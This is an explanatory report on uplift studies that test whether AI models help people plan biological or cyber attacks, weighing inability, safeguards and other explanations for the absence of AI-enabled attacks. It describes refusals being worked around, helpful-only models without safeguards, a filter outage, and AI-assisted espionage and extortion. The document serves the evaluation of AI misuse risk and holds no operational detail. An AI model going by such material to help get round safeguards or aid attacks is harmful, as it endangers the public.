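# Biological and cyber uplift studies as tests of whether inability explains the absence of AI-enabled attacks

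## The absence of AI-enabled attacks and the explanations offered for it

An uplift study measures how much an AI model helps people with a task that could contribute to serious harm, such as producing a virus or breaking into a computer network. Researchers give some participants a model, leave the others with ordinary tools such as the internet, and compare how well the two groups do. AI companies and outside researchers have run such studies since 2023, mostly on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and companies use the results to decide how tightly to guard a new model.

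Chatbots built on large language models have been in wide public use since late 2022, but in those four years no attacker is known to have caused a catastrophe that depended on using one. One possible explanation, the inability explanation, is that the models were not good enough to help. Uplift studies test this directly by giving people a model and observing what they can then do.

### The record and its limits

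AI-enabled biological attacks have not happened, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* In September 2026, Guerra was still urging governments, in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, to act before such weapons become "demonstrably effective".

In cyber, by contrast, less severe misuse is common. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents the most notable cases the company has found, which include espionage, data theft and extortion, all carried out with the help of its Claude models. These cases did real damage, but none was a catastrophe. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in ASIS International's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, also distinguishes between the harm AI systems already cause and further risks that "have not yet materialized".

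Sources differ on how severe an event must be to count. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios with at least 100 casualties. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses "epidemic" only for events that cause more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. No known AI-enabled biological attack has caused 100 casualties. Casualty thresholds are harder to apply to cyberattacks, which mostly harm finances, data and services.

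The absence of AI-enabled attacks also refers only to completed attacks that depended on AI. Attempts do not count, and neither do attacks in which a chatbot supplied only what a search engine would have. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users hid their countries while seeking help to enhance pathogens or toxins. Anthropic could not determine whether that research was legitimate, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

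### The rival explanations

Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, built a simple model of bioterrorism by individuals and very small groups that helps to keep the explanations apart. In outline, it multiplies five quantities:

*epidemics per year = people of a given type × share able to make the virus × share not caught or stopped × share who would try that year × chance that a release spreads*

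A sixth quantity, the number of deaths, turns the result into expected harm. The absence of attacks shows only that the product has been small, not which factor kept it small, because a single factor near zero is enough.

According to the inability explanation, the share of people able to do the work an attack requires stayed low because AI barely raised it. Steph Guerra, lead author of a report on AI and biological weapons from the research organisation RAND, took roughly this view in August 2026. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) quotes Guerra as saying that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, is less reassured. Kaelber thinks AI tools already beat experts at certain design tasks, and that an attacker's remaining obstacle is the need for the biology supply chain.

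Another possible explanation is that safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) stop models from giving harmful help they could otherwise give. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic attributed the low risk from its older and smaller models to limited ability, and thought they would add little danger even if attackers had full access to them. For its stronger models, it relied on AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards that it first activated in May 2025. But safeguards differ between developers. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025) reported that Chinese models of comparable ability complied with 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for American ones. If that is right, one company's safeguards cannot fully explain the absence of attacks, because an attacker could have used another company's model. Safeguards could explain it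 only if the poorly guarded models were also too weak to help attackers much, so inability would still be part of the explanation.

Perhaps few people want to carry out such attacks. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in biological and biomedical sciences, Transformer notes, yet biological attacks were very rare long before AI. "Most people don't want to do terrorism," David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher, told the magazine. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has voiced the worry that AI could give the necessary skills to people who want to kill, who in the past mostly lacked them. So even if this explanation holds for the past, it may not hold in the future.

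Attackers also face obstacles that AI may do little to remove, including obtaining materials and premises, doing the physical work and avoiding the police. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes the report's uncertainty about how far AI raises biological risk in the real world, which stems partly from such practical barriers. But Righetti counts operational planning among the things a future model might help with, and Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that cheaper DNA synthesis and standardised kits have already lowered the material barrier without help from chatbots. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed preferred a picture of layered defences, in which no single layer stops every attempt and losing several at once multiplies the danger.

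Delay could also explain part of the record, though it is a better explanation for biology than for cyber. Anthropic's February report assumes that making a biological weapon takes months, and that a non-expert would need dozens of exchanges with a model over weeks or longer. On that assumption, a model that became capable in the summer of 2026 might not have led to a recorded attack by December. The lag looks shorter in cyber. In November 2025, Anthropic documented a largely autonomous method of attack in a single suspected state campaign. By the following summer, according to its threat report, the method had reached every class of attacker the company investigated.

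Last, an attack may have happened without anyone recognising it. Mass deaths are hard to hide, but their origin is not always clear. Righetti lists the 1977 influenza outbreak as a possible accidental release, and scholars were still debating whether it was one decades later. After a cyberattack, investigators might identify the attacker but never learn what part a model played. For mass-casualty attacks, this seems the weakest of the explanations, because everyone would have had to misread the cause of a disaster.

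### Two senses of inability

"The models could not help" can mean two things. One is model inability, where the model lacks the knowledge or skill and its answers are wrong, vague or incomplete. The other is user inability, where the model gives good help but the person still fails to finish the job. A better model fixes model inability by definition, but it may do little for user inability.

The difference between having information and being able to use it is clearest in laboratory biology. Transformer points out that all the textbooks on earth will not enable a theatre student to pipette exactly 50 microlitres without contaminating the sample. Biologists call this kind of skill tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in text. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a large gap between designing a biological threat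 with an AI system and executing the design, especially for people without relevant expertise.

Researchers disagree about how much of that gap a model could close. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models on virology, suspects that some tacit knowledge consists of many scattered facts that humans can hold in mind together only after years of practice. A language model can hold them without the practice. If he is right, better models will overcome part of what looks like user inability. Anthropic's February report says that experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, and lists this among the reasons it is uncertain how test scores translate into real danger.

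Both kinds of inability also depend on who is using the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A model that is useless to one attacker might therefore be decisive for another. The same review notes that a model can do more when software lets it plan and use other tools, making it an AI agent that carries out a task itself over many steps. Agents are especially important for cyberattacks, which take place entirely on computers, so the human operator's lack of skill matters less than in biology, where somebody still has to handle the materials.

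User inability is easy to confuse with obstacles that AI does not affect. Good advice might in principle fix a novice's failure to keep cells alive, but it would not change a supplier's refusal to sell to that novice.

### Why a clean record is ambiguous

An observation supports a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. If no model released so far could have helped anyone carry out a catastrophic attack, there would have been no AI-enabled catastrophic attacks whether safeguards were excellent, poor, or absent, so the absence of attacks would not be evidence about whether safeguards work. If models could have helped, some attacks might have been expected, and their absence is some evidence that safeguards held, that few people wanted to attack, or that other obstacles stopped those who did.

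An accident at Anthropic shows that a lack of recorded misuse can be very weak evidence that none occurred. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's blocking filters for biological weapons did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which cites the company's August risk report. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The fault also disabled the logging of flagged conversations, so Anthropic had to search the transcripts afterwards. An AI model marked 1,197 of them as high risk. Nearly all came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety testing, and staff who read the remaining 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

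A sample of 50,000 people is too small to show whether the filters were necessary or whether the models had anything dangerous to offer, because so few people would try to make such a virus. The highest rate in Righetti's model is about 0.3 attempts per million capable people per year. At that rate, 50,000 capable people would make about 0.014 attempts in eleven months, so the most likely finding was no misuse, whatever the models could do. Although no attack had occurred, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

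The explanations also imply different future risks. If attacks are absent because models aren't capable enough, that protection ends when a sufficiently capable model appears, perhaps with no earlier attacks to serve as a warning. If safeguards are preventing attacks, the protection lasts as long as developers maintain them and attackers have no equally capable alternative. If few people are willing to attack, the danger grows as more people gain the necessary skill.

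### What uplift means and what the studies can test

Uplift is the gain in what a person can do with an AI model over what the same person could do with other tools. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* gives nearly the same definition and lists the other tools as internet search, open literature and community forums. Anthropic's threat report instead applies the word to harm done by real attackers, and assesses how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The baseline can also be another AI model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared a new model, Beam, with an existing one, Kimi K3, to find out what releasing Beam would add. Such a comparison answers a narrower question, because it would show no difference between two models if both helped a great deal or if neither helped at all.

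The evidence comes from several types of test:

- Knowledge tests put questions to the model alone, for example about why a laboratory procedure failed, and compare its answers with those of experts. They measure what a model knows. Strictly they are not uplift studies unless people also take them with and without the model.
- In planning trials, participants write a plan for an attack and specialists grade it. Anthropic's trials gave them up to two days. Nobody carries out any step, and many of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, doubted that a written plan says much about a real threat.
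- Wet-lab trials take place in a laboratory where participants handle biological materials. For safety the organisers substitute harmless tasks that call on similar skills.
- Cyber trials set people security problems with and without a model and record how many they solve, or how fast. Related tests let an AI agent attempt the problems by itself.

All of these concern people who might misuse AI. Whether a model might cause harm while pursuing its own aims is a separate question with its own methods. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on sabotage by its models excludes scenarios in which deliberate human wrongdoing is central.

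To separate ability from safeguards, researchers often use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. The explanations then lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What uplift studies should find if it is correct |
|---|---|
| Model inability | No gain, even in written work with a helpful-only model |
| User inability | A gain on paper that shrinks or disappears when participants must complete the task |
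| Safeguards | A gain with a helpful-only model, and little or none with the public version |
| Few willing attackers | Any result, since the organisers recruit volunteers and supply the motive |
| Obstacles AI does not touch | Possibly a large gain, since the organisers also supply materials and permission |
| Delay | A gain with recent models that was absent with older ones |
| Undetected attacks | A gain with models already public when the attack took place |

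A large gain on a realistic task would be strong evidence against inability, but it would be consistent with most of the other explanations. Inability predicts no gain, but a study would also tend to find none if it had too few participants or if they used the model badly.

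## How an uplift study works and what its result can rule out

Most uplift studies are randomised controlled trials, the design used to test drugs, with access to an AI model in place of the drug. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and 15 of the 16 studies they discussed used this design. It suits AI less well than medicine, and the mismatches affect how much a result can show about inability.

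### The steps of a study

Researchers first choose what kind of attacker to study. They cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students and professionals instead. Paskov and colleagues point out that these people have different motives and work under different constraints. Studies also differ in whom they count as a novice. For its biological scenario, the Amazon study reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* wanted people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. It invited over 7,000 people across four types of weapon and ended with 527 usable participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial with 153 people, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

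Participants are then randomly assigned to work with or without the model. If they chose their own group, the more motivated or skilled ones might prefer the AI group, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of motivation or skill. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, more reliably in large groups. In the laboratory trial, an independent statistician drew the assignments from a public source of random numbers and hid them from the study staff.

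The control group may use the internet but not AI, and this is hard to enforce. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients who aren't given the drug probably can't get it. Anyone can open a chatbot, and search engines now show AI-written summaries, which Hong and colleagues had to block. If control participants use AI anyway, the groups become more alike and the measured uplift shrinks. The model can also change during the study. Another interviewee, who was preparing a cyber trial, noticed that supposedly the same model had begun to refuse more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

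The harmless substitute task must be similar enough to the dangerous one that success at it suggests ability at the other, and narrow enough for the study to be feasible. This narrowness limits what a null result (no statistically significant difference between the groups) can rule out, because an attacker might take a route the researchers did not test. Researchers should decide in advance what will count as success, so that they cannot later pick the measure that gives the answer they prefer.

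Specialists then score the work without knowing which group produced it. Each plan in Amazon's study received four to six expert ratings, with an extra expert added when two disagreed widely. Laboratory work requires less judgement because instruments can measure the product, but Hong and colleagues still mixed the two groups' samples before testing them. Participants, however, know whether they are using a chatbot. If they expect it to help, they may persist longer, and some of the measured uplift will come from confidence.

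Finally, the researchers compare the groups. They use a significance test to calculate the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the model made no difference. By convention, they call the gap statistically significant if that probability is below 5%. A confidence interval is more useful for judging inability, because it gives the range of effects that fit the data. If that range runs from a slight drop in the success rate to a tripling of it, a null result rules out very little, because the data are still consistent with a large benefit from the model.

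### What the result means with safeguards on or off

Developers use the claim that models lack dangerous abilities to justify releasing them, as well as to explain why attacks have not happened. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would mostly argue that the model lacked dangerous abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes this inability case from a control case, which relies on safeguards against misuse and is needed once the model has such abilities. Which case an uplift study can support depends on whether the researchers left the safeguards on.

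| | No uplift found | Uplift found |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | Inability and refusal could each explain the result | Both inability and safeguards become weaker explanations |
| Safeguards off | Inability becomes a stronger explanation | Inability becomes weaker, and safeguards remain a candidate |

A finding of no uplift is hard to interpret when the models' safeguards are on. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a cyber trial with 157 participants, the estimated gains were mostly not significant. But half of those with AI access met refusals, and 40% of that half had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore cannot show whether the models lacked the skill or had it and refused to use it.

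If researchers turn the safeguards off and still find no uplift, refusal can't explain the result, so it supports inability. The result doesn't show whether the model or the user was unable, but researchers can test this by giving the model the same problems by itself. If it answers them well but people using it do no better than the control group, the weakness is probably in what people do with the answers.

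Turning safeguards "off" can mean several things. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that check conversations for dangerous content, but a model without those filters may still decline some requests because of its refusal training. Removing that training can damage the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* mentions an OpenAI report in which the safeguarded version of a model outscored the unsafeguarded one on two chemical and biological tests. The unsafeguarded version therefore does not always show the most a model can do, so STREAM recommends testing both.

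Uplift with safeguards off shows that the model can help with that task. Safeguards could then explain the absence of AI-enabled attacks, but so could a lack of willing attackers.

When participants gain from a model with its safeguards on, the model was able to help and did not refuse. This weakens both inability and safeguards as explanations for the absence of attacks, but how much it weakens the safeguards explanation depends on the task. A harmless task may not trigger a filter built to catch weapons requests. If a novice gets good advice on growing ordinary cells, that shows the model can teach laboratory work, but it shows much less about how the model would respond to a request for help with a dangerous virus.

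A single study could address much of this by comparing a group without AI, a group with the public version and a group with a helpful-only model. The gap between the two AI groups would measure how much help the safeguards withheld.

### Relative uplift and sufficiency

Testing the inability explanation requires knowing whether AI's help was enough for an attack to succeed. Many uplift results show only how much better people did with AI than without it, and a large relative gain can still leave almost everyone failing.

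Suppose an attack has five steps that must all succeed, and their outcomes are independent. If a novice has a 30% chance at each step without AI, the chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 50%, the chance of completing all five rises to 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%. The relative uplift for the whole attack is almost thirteenfold, but about 97 in 100 attempts still fail.

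Whether a 3% chance is "enough" depends on how many people try. With one attempt, by far the most likely outcome is still no attack. Ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 27% of the time, compared with 2.4% without AI. So a model could substantially raise the risk of an attack even though no attack would still be the most likely outcome.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* treats the two questions separately. Amazon counted uplift as "material" only if some measure of the plans rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of that measure's scale. The rise also had to appear both when participants wrote plans from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise plans they had written without it. A separate test compared the experts' estimates of an attack's chance of success with rates from historical attempts.

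The two tests sometimes gave different results. Plans for chemical attacks written with the model did not meet the standard for material uplift, but the experts estimated that the plans had an 11% chance of causing mass casualties, which exceeded the historical benchmark. That estimate is only a projection, and exceeding the benchmark does not show that AI was responsible for the higher chance of success.

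Amazon's 10% margin can also miss large relative increases in risk. On a scale from 0% to 100%, it means ten percentage points, so a rise in the chance of mass casualties from 1% to 9% would not count as material, even though it would make a successful attack nine times as likely. Ignoring small absolute changes is sensible for ordinary products, but such changes may account for much of the risk of rare catastrophes.

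### How many participants a study needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect of that size. Power depends heavily on the number of participants, especially when few people succeed.

Take a task that 5% of people complete without AI. For two groups of *n* people each, a standard approximation links the success rate without AI, *p₁*, to the lowest rate with AI, *p₂*, that the study can reliably detect:

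*2 arcsin √p₂ − 2 arcsin √p₁ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)*

The arcsine transformation corrects for random variation being smaller when a success rate is close to zero. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, allowing for an effect in either direction, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With 150 people in each group, the right-hand side is about 0.32. The term for a 5% success rate is 0.45, so the term for *p₂* must be 0.77, which corresponds to a success rate of about 14%.

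| People in each group | Success rate with AI that the study would detect 80% of the time | Increase over 5% | Chance of detecting a true doubling, from 5% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 23% | nearly fivefold | 16% |
| 150 | about 14% | nearly threefold | 38% |
| 500 | about 10% | about twofold | 86% |

A study with 50 people in each group would miss a real doubling about five times in six. A null result would be decent evidence against a fivefold increase but almost none against a doubling. RAND's 2024 exercise on planning biological attacks had only 15 teams in total, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework*.

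Researchers also have to guess the success rate before they start. Hong and colleagues planned for about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to finish the central laboratory tasks. Far fewer did, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Giving credit for partial progress lets a study detect smaller effects because it has more successes to compare, since more participants reach the middle of a task than the end. But an attack requires completing the whole task, so partial scores are better for detecting relative uplift than for determining whether the help was enough for an attack to succeed.

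*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level, 0.5% instead of 5%, for new claims about cause and effect. With 150 people in each group, this would raise the lowest reliably detectable success rate from about 14% to about 18%. The stricter level reduces false positives but makes real effects easier to miss. Failing to detect that a model helps with a catastrophic weapon could be much worse than a false positive, so a developer could reasonably add safeguards on weaker evidence than a journal would require.

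Even if none of 50 people with AI finishes a task, the true success rate could still be nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. The average participant may also be the wrong person to study. As Paskov and colleagues note, decisions about safety often depend on rare or hostile behaviour, and a trial with a few dozen volunteers may include nobody as capable or determined as the attacker who matters.

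### Errors in each direction

A larger study gives a more precise estimate, but that does not help if the study's conditions differ from those an attacker would face. Some differences make AI look less useful than it is, and others make an attack look easier than it is.

Weak elicitation is a common reason for underestimating a model. Elicitation means the prompting, tools and practice needed to get a model's best performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites evidence that individual elicitation techniques can raise a model's test scores to those of considerably bigger models. In a trial, participants do much of this work themselves. An AI company employee told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably gain little from it, but might succeed after six months of learning. Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training. Of those with AI, 40%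 never uploaded an image for a model to examine, though nobody knows whether uploading one would have helped them.

A trial also stops after hours, days or weeks, while an attacker can keep trying, consult the model after each failure and perhaps find a collaborator. A team may use AI differently from a person working alone, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* treats uplift to groups and institutions as a separate threat that needs its own study.

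Other conditions favour the participants. The laboratory trial provided an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so nobody had to set one up or persuade a supplier to sell to them. The organisers also divided the work into separate tasks, which participants never had to combine into a single project. Amazon's scenarios fixed the weapon and the target in advance. Experts who write a task do some of the attacker's thinking, including working out what needs to be done. Volunteers also don't have to hide from the police or fear prison.

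These advantages make success in a trial a poor guide to success in an attack, and the trial could overstate an attacker's chances. They do not necessarily exaggerate the uplift, however, because both groups receive the same equipment. The trial could even understate how much AI adds if AI would have been especially good at planning purchases or organising the project, because participants do not have to do those jobs. METR, which evaluates AI models, published an account of the laboratory trial by one of the trial's organisers, who thinks it is still unknown whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects in biology.

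### Why results age

The METR account also explains why it is hard to run large trials fast enough to keep up with new models. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, which is far too short for a trial of that size.

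Money was a smaller obstacle than staffing. LAB-Bench, a leading set of biology questions for AI models, cost more, at $2.9 million, but researchers can reuse its questions on each new model, while each new trial needs new participants. Once researchers have recruited them, adding another model is fairly easy, and the hard part is finding people who can organise the work. METR proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests, which companies can run on every model, predict what people can do in practice.

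That schedule assumes that a company can correct a mistake after release. If a trial finds unexpected uplift from a model that runs on the company's own servers, the company can tighten its safeguards. But it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so a result that arrives six months late may be too late to act on.

In cyber, results can become outdated within a year. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, publicly available models working as agents solved every challenge they attempted in under an hour. Some of those challenges had been too hard for both novices and fairly skilled users working with 2025 chatbots.

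If people could not complete a task with the models of mid-2025, that null result helps explain why nobody used those models in an attack at the time, no matter how capable later models are. It is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It can also become outdated for the mid-2025 models, because people keep finding better ways to use a model long after its release.

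## Biological attack-planning studies of 2023 and 2024 models

The earliest biological uplift studies tested only attack planning. They cover models released up to mid-2024, which were far weaker than today's, so inability looks most plausible as an explanation for the absence of AI-enabled attacks in this period.

These studies followed a 2023 exercise in which Soice and colleagues asked three small groups of students without scientific training to find out how far chatbots could help them plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that the models would give wide access to agents capable of causing a pandemic. But as Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, no group did the exercise with the internet alone, so it could not show what the chatbots had added.

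### RAND's planning exercise

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, supplied the missing comparison with people who had only the internet. At RAND, they divided 36 researchers into 12 "cells" of three to play violent groups in four fictional scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one also had a model called LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. They withheld the models' names to keep readers from drawing conclusions about particular products, and say only that both were available in the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes the exercise as a test of GPT-4, but RAND's report does not confirm this.

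Each cell had seven weeks to write a detailed plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. The organisers aimed to give every cell a strategist, a person with experience in biology and a person who knew language models well. Not all participants were specialists in bioterrorism, and nobody carried out any part of a plan.

Eight adjudicators, four from biology and four from security, scored the plans on a 9-point scale. A score of 1 meant that the plan was unworkable, 7 or above that it was satisfactory, and 9 that it had no flaws. The adjudicators first scored the plans separately, then met for two days to hear the reasons behind the highest and lowest scores, and then scored them again. The authors combined the two kinds of score into one measure:

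*viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)*

This is a geometric mean, which penalises unbalanced plans. A plan that scores 3 on both counts has a viability of 3.0, while one that scores 5 and 1 has a viability of only 2.2, although both have an ordinary average of 3. The penalty makes sense because an attack fails if either its biology or its logistics fails.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
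|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |
| Average biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Average operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 |

The eight cells with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the internet-only cells, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). LLM A's cells scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only cells and LLM B's scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was significant. No cell produced a satisfactory plan, with or without a model.

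Mouton and colleagues do not report a confidence interval, but readers can work out a rough one from the t-value of −0.49. A t-value is the difference divided by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance. The standard error is therefore 0.22 ÷ 0.49, or about 0.45 points. With only 12 cells, a 95% interval extends about 2.2 standard errors in each direction:

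*−0.22 ± 2.2 × 0.45 ≈ −1.2 to +0.8*

The data are consistent with anything from the model making plans considerably worse to improving them by 0.8 points. According to the paper, the sample could detect a change of about 1.0 point. By the same calculation, a true gain of that size would have reached statistical significance only about half the time.

The result is more informative about whether the help was sufficient. Adding 0.8 points, the most favourable estimate in the interval, to the internet-only average gives about 4.3, which is still in the range the adjudicators called "problematic" and well short of 7. Even then, the average cell with a model would not have produced a workable plan. This average is weaker evidence about an unusually able group, and the scores are the adjudicators' opinions of plans nobody tried.

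Mouton and colleagues also admit that their participants may not have represented real attackers well, and that the study's design may have kept participants from developing a realistic plan. Either problem could produce a null result even if the models were dangerous.

### Refusals and the make-up of the teams

The researchers tested both models with their safeguards on, and LLM A declined to answer many detailed questions. Most of the cells using it complained about this afterwards, and one said it had "defaulted to using Google instead". Those cells worked in much the same way as the internet-only cells, so their similar scores are unsurprising and show little about what LLM A could have done if it had answered.

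The separate biology and operations scores fit this reading. LLM A's cells scored 0.50 points below the internet-only cells on biology, where refusals hampered them most, and 0.88 points above them on operations. The operations difference came closer to statistical significance than any other comparison (p = 0.14), but the authors warn that it may be chance and that the chat logs do not show that the model caused it.

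LLM B is a better test of inability because it answered more freely. The cells using it still did slightly worse than those without a model. Mouton and colleagues suggest that the cells may have trusted wrong answers, and that checking answers, working around refusals and waiting for output in small pieces all took time. One cell thought the model might be of no net benefit once they had verified its answers. These results would be expected if the model was not good enough to help, but they come from only four cells.

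Three extra cells worked on the third scenario, and their scores suggest that the people mattered more than the model. Two of these cells had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or of language models. The one with LLM A scored 2.12, the third-lowest of all 15 cells, and the one with LLM B scored 1.25, the lowest. RAND had no comparable cell with only the internet, so the scores don't show whether the models helped these people. Any help they got did not bring them up to the level of the better-qualified cells.

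RAND added the remaining cell after seeing that others were struggling to get useful answers. Its members were highly experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations. Using LLM B, they scored 5.24, the highest of any cell. But they finished late, so only four experts scored their plan and it never went through the group discussion. That discussion had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would leave them at about 4.7, below the best of the original cells.

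The study attributes this cell's biology score mainly to diligent reading of the scientific literature. The cell's members also did not rely on the model for the central parts of their operational plan. If people without biological training could do this well from published papers, a lack of information may not have been the main thing holding attackers back. A model that only supplied information would then add little, however accurate it was.

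### The companies' own trials

RAND had no version of either model without safeguards, but OpenAI could test its own model without them. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month, describes a trial with 50 biology PhDs who had professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The PhDs with GPT-4 used a research-only version that answered dangerous questions directly (a helpful-only model), while the students with GPT-4 used the standard version.

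Participants answered five research questions, one for each stage from the initial idea to release, rather than planning a whole attack. They worked in a supervised session of up to five hours, and only two of the 100 ran out of time. The contractor Gryphon Scientific wrote the questions, and its experts marked the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4. Gryphon had also supplied 18 of the 45 participants in RAND's exercise.

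Access to the model raised the PhDs' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness, which measured how much of the necessary detail an answer included, rose by 0.82 for the PhDs and 0.41 for the students. The completeness gains may partly be due to chatbots writing at length, while people using a search engine do not always note down everything they find. OpenAI found no sign that the model saved time.

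The PhDs gained more from AI than the students did, but they also used a version of the model without the safeguards. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or technical error, compared with about 1% of the PhDs'. OpenAI noticed that students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around refusals. The PhDs' larger gain could therefore come from their expertise, the missing safeguards or both.

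None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. It used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each would have to meet a threshold of 0.25%. This guards against running many tests and reporting one that succeeds by chance. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested total accuracy alone.

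The PhDs more likely than not made a small real gain, but the uncorrected test would be convincing only if OpenAI had chosen total accuracy as its measure in advance. The correction also makes a real danger easier to miss, which OpenAI considered the worse mistake.

A small gain in accuracy is far from a successful attack. In principle, only a score of 10 meant that an answer was good enough to complete its stage, and very few participants scored 9 or higher on any question except the one about the initial idea. For security, OpenAI also based each question on a different agent and process, so participants didn't have to make their five answers fit together, as an attacker would. However, GPT-4 had no web browsing or data-analysis tools in the trial, and some participants with access to GPT-4 chose not to use it, so the scores may understate what it could do.

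Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, from 2024, describes a trial that separated the effect of safeguards more clearly. One group answered harmful biological questions with the internet alone, one used Claude 3 with its safeguards, and one used it without them. People using the version without safeguards were slightly more accurate and took less time than those with the internet alone. People using the version with safeguards showed no change in accuracy or time compared with the internet-only group.

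This is the pattern one would expect if safeguards were blocking useful help, but there was little help to block. Anthropic had decided to investigate further if the model raised the accuracy of people below expert level by more than 25%, and the gain was smaller than that. The model card does not give the exact gains, the number of participants or a significance test. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists the trial as having 30 participants and no significant uplift. If the groups were equal in size, each had about ten people, so the trial could detect only very large effects. The framework also describes the participants as experts. If that is right, the trial did not quite test the people Anthropic's threshold applied to.

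Meta reached a similar result for Llama 3, which it let anyone download. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that two-person teams with low or moderate skill spent six hours planning attacks, and those with Llama 3 did not do significantly better than those without it. The null result matters more here because Meta cannot recall the model.

### Disputes over the null results

Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both RAND and OpenAI had overstated their findings. RAND had tested only planning, but announced that language models did not raise the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. OpenAI wrote of uplift in creating biological threats after testing only whether people could find information. The body of RAND's report is more careful, stating that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". But it also concludes that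 attack planning was beyond the models of summer 2023, which is a firm conclusion for a study with 12 teams and models that refused some of the questions.

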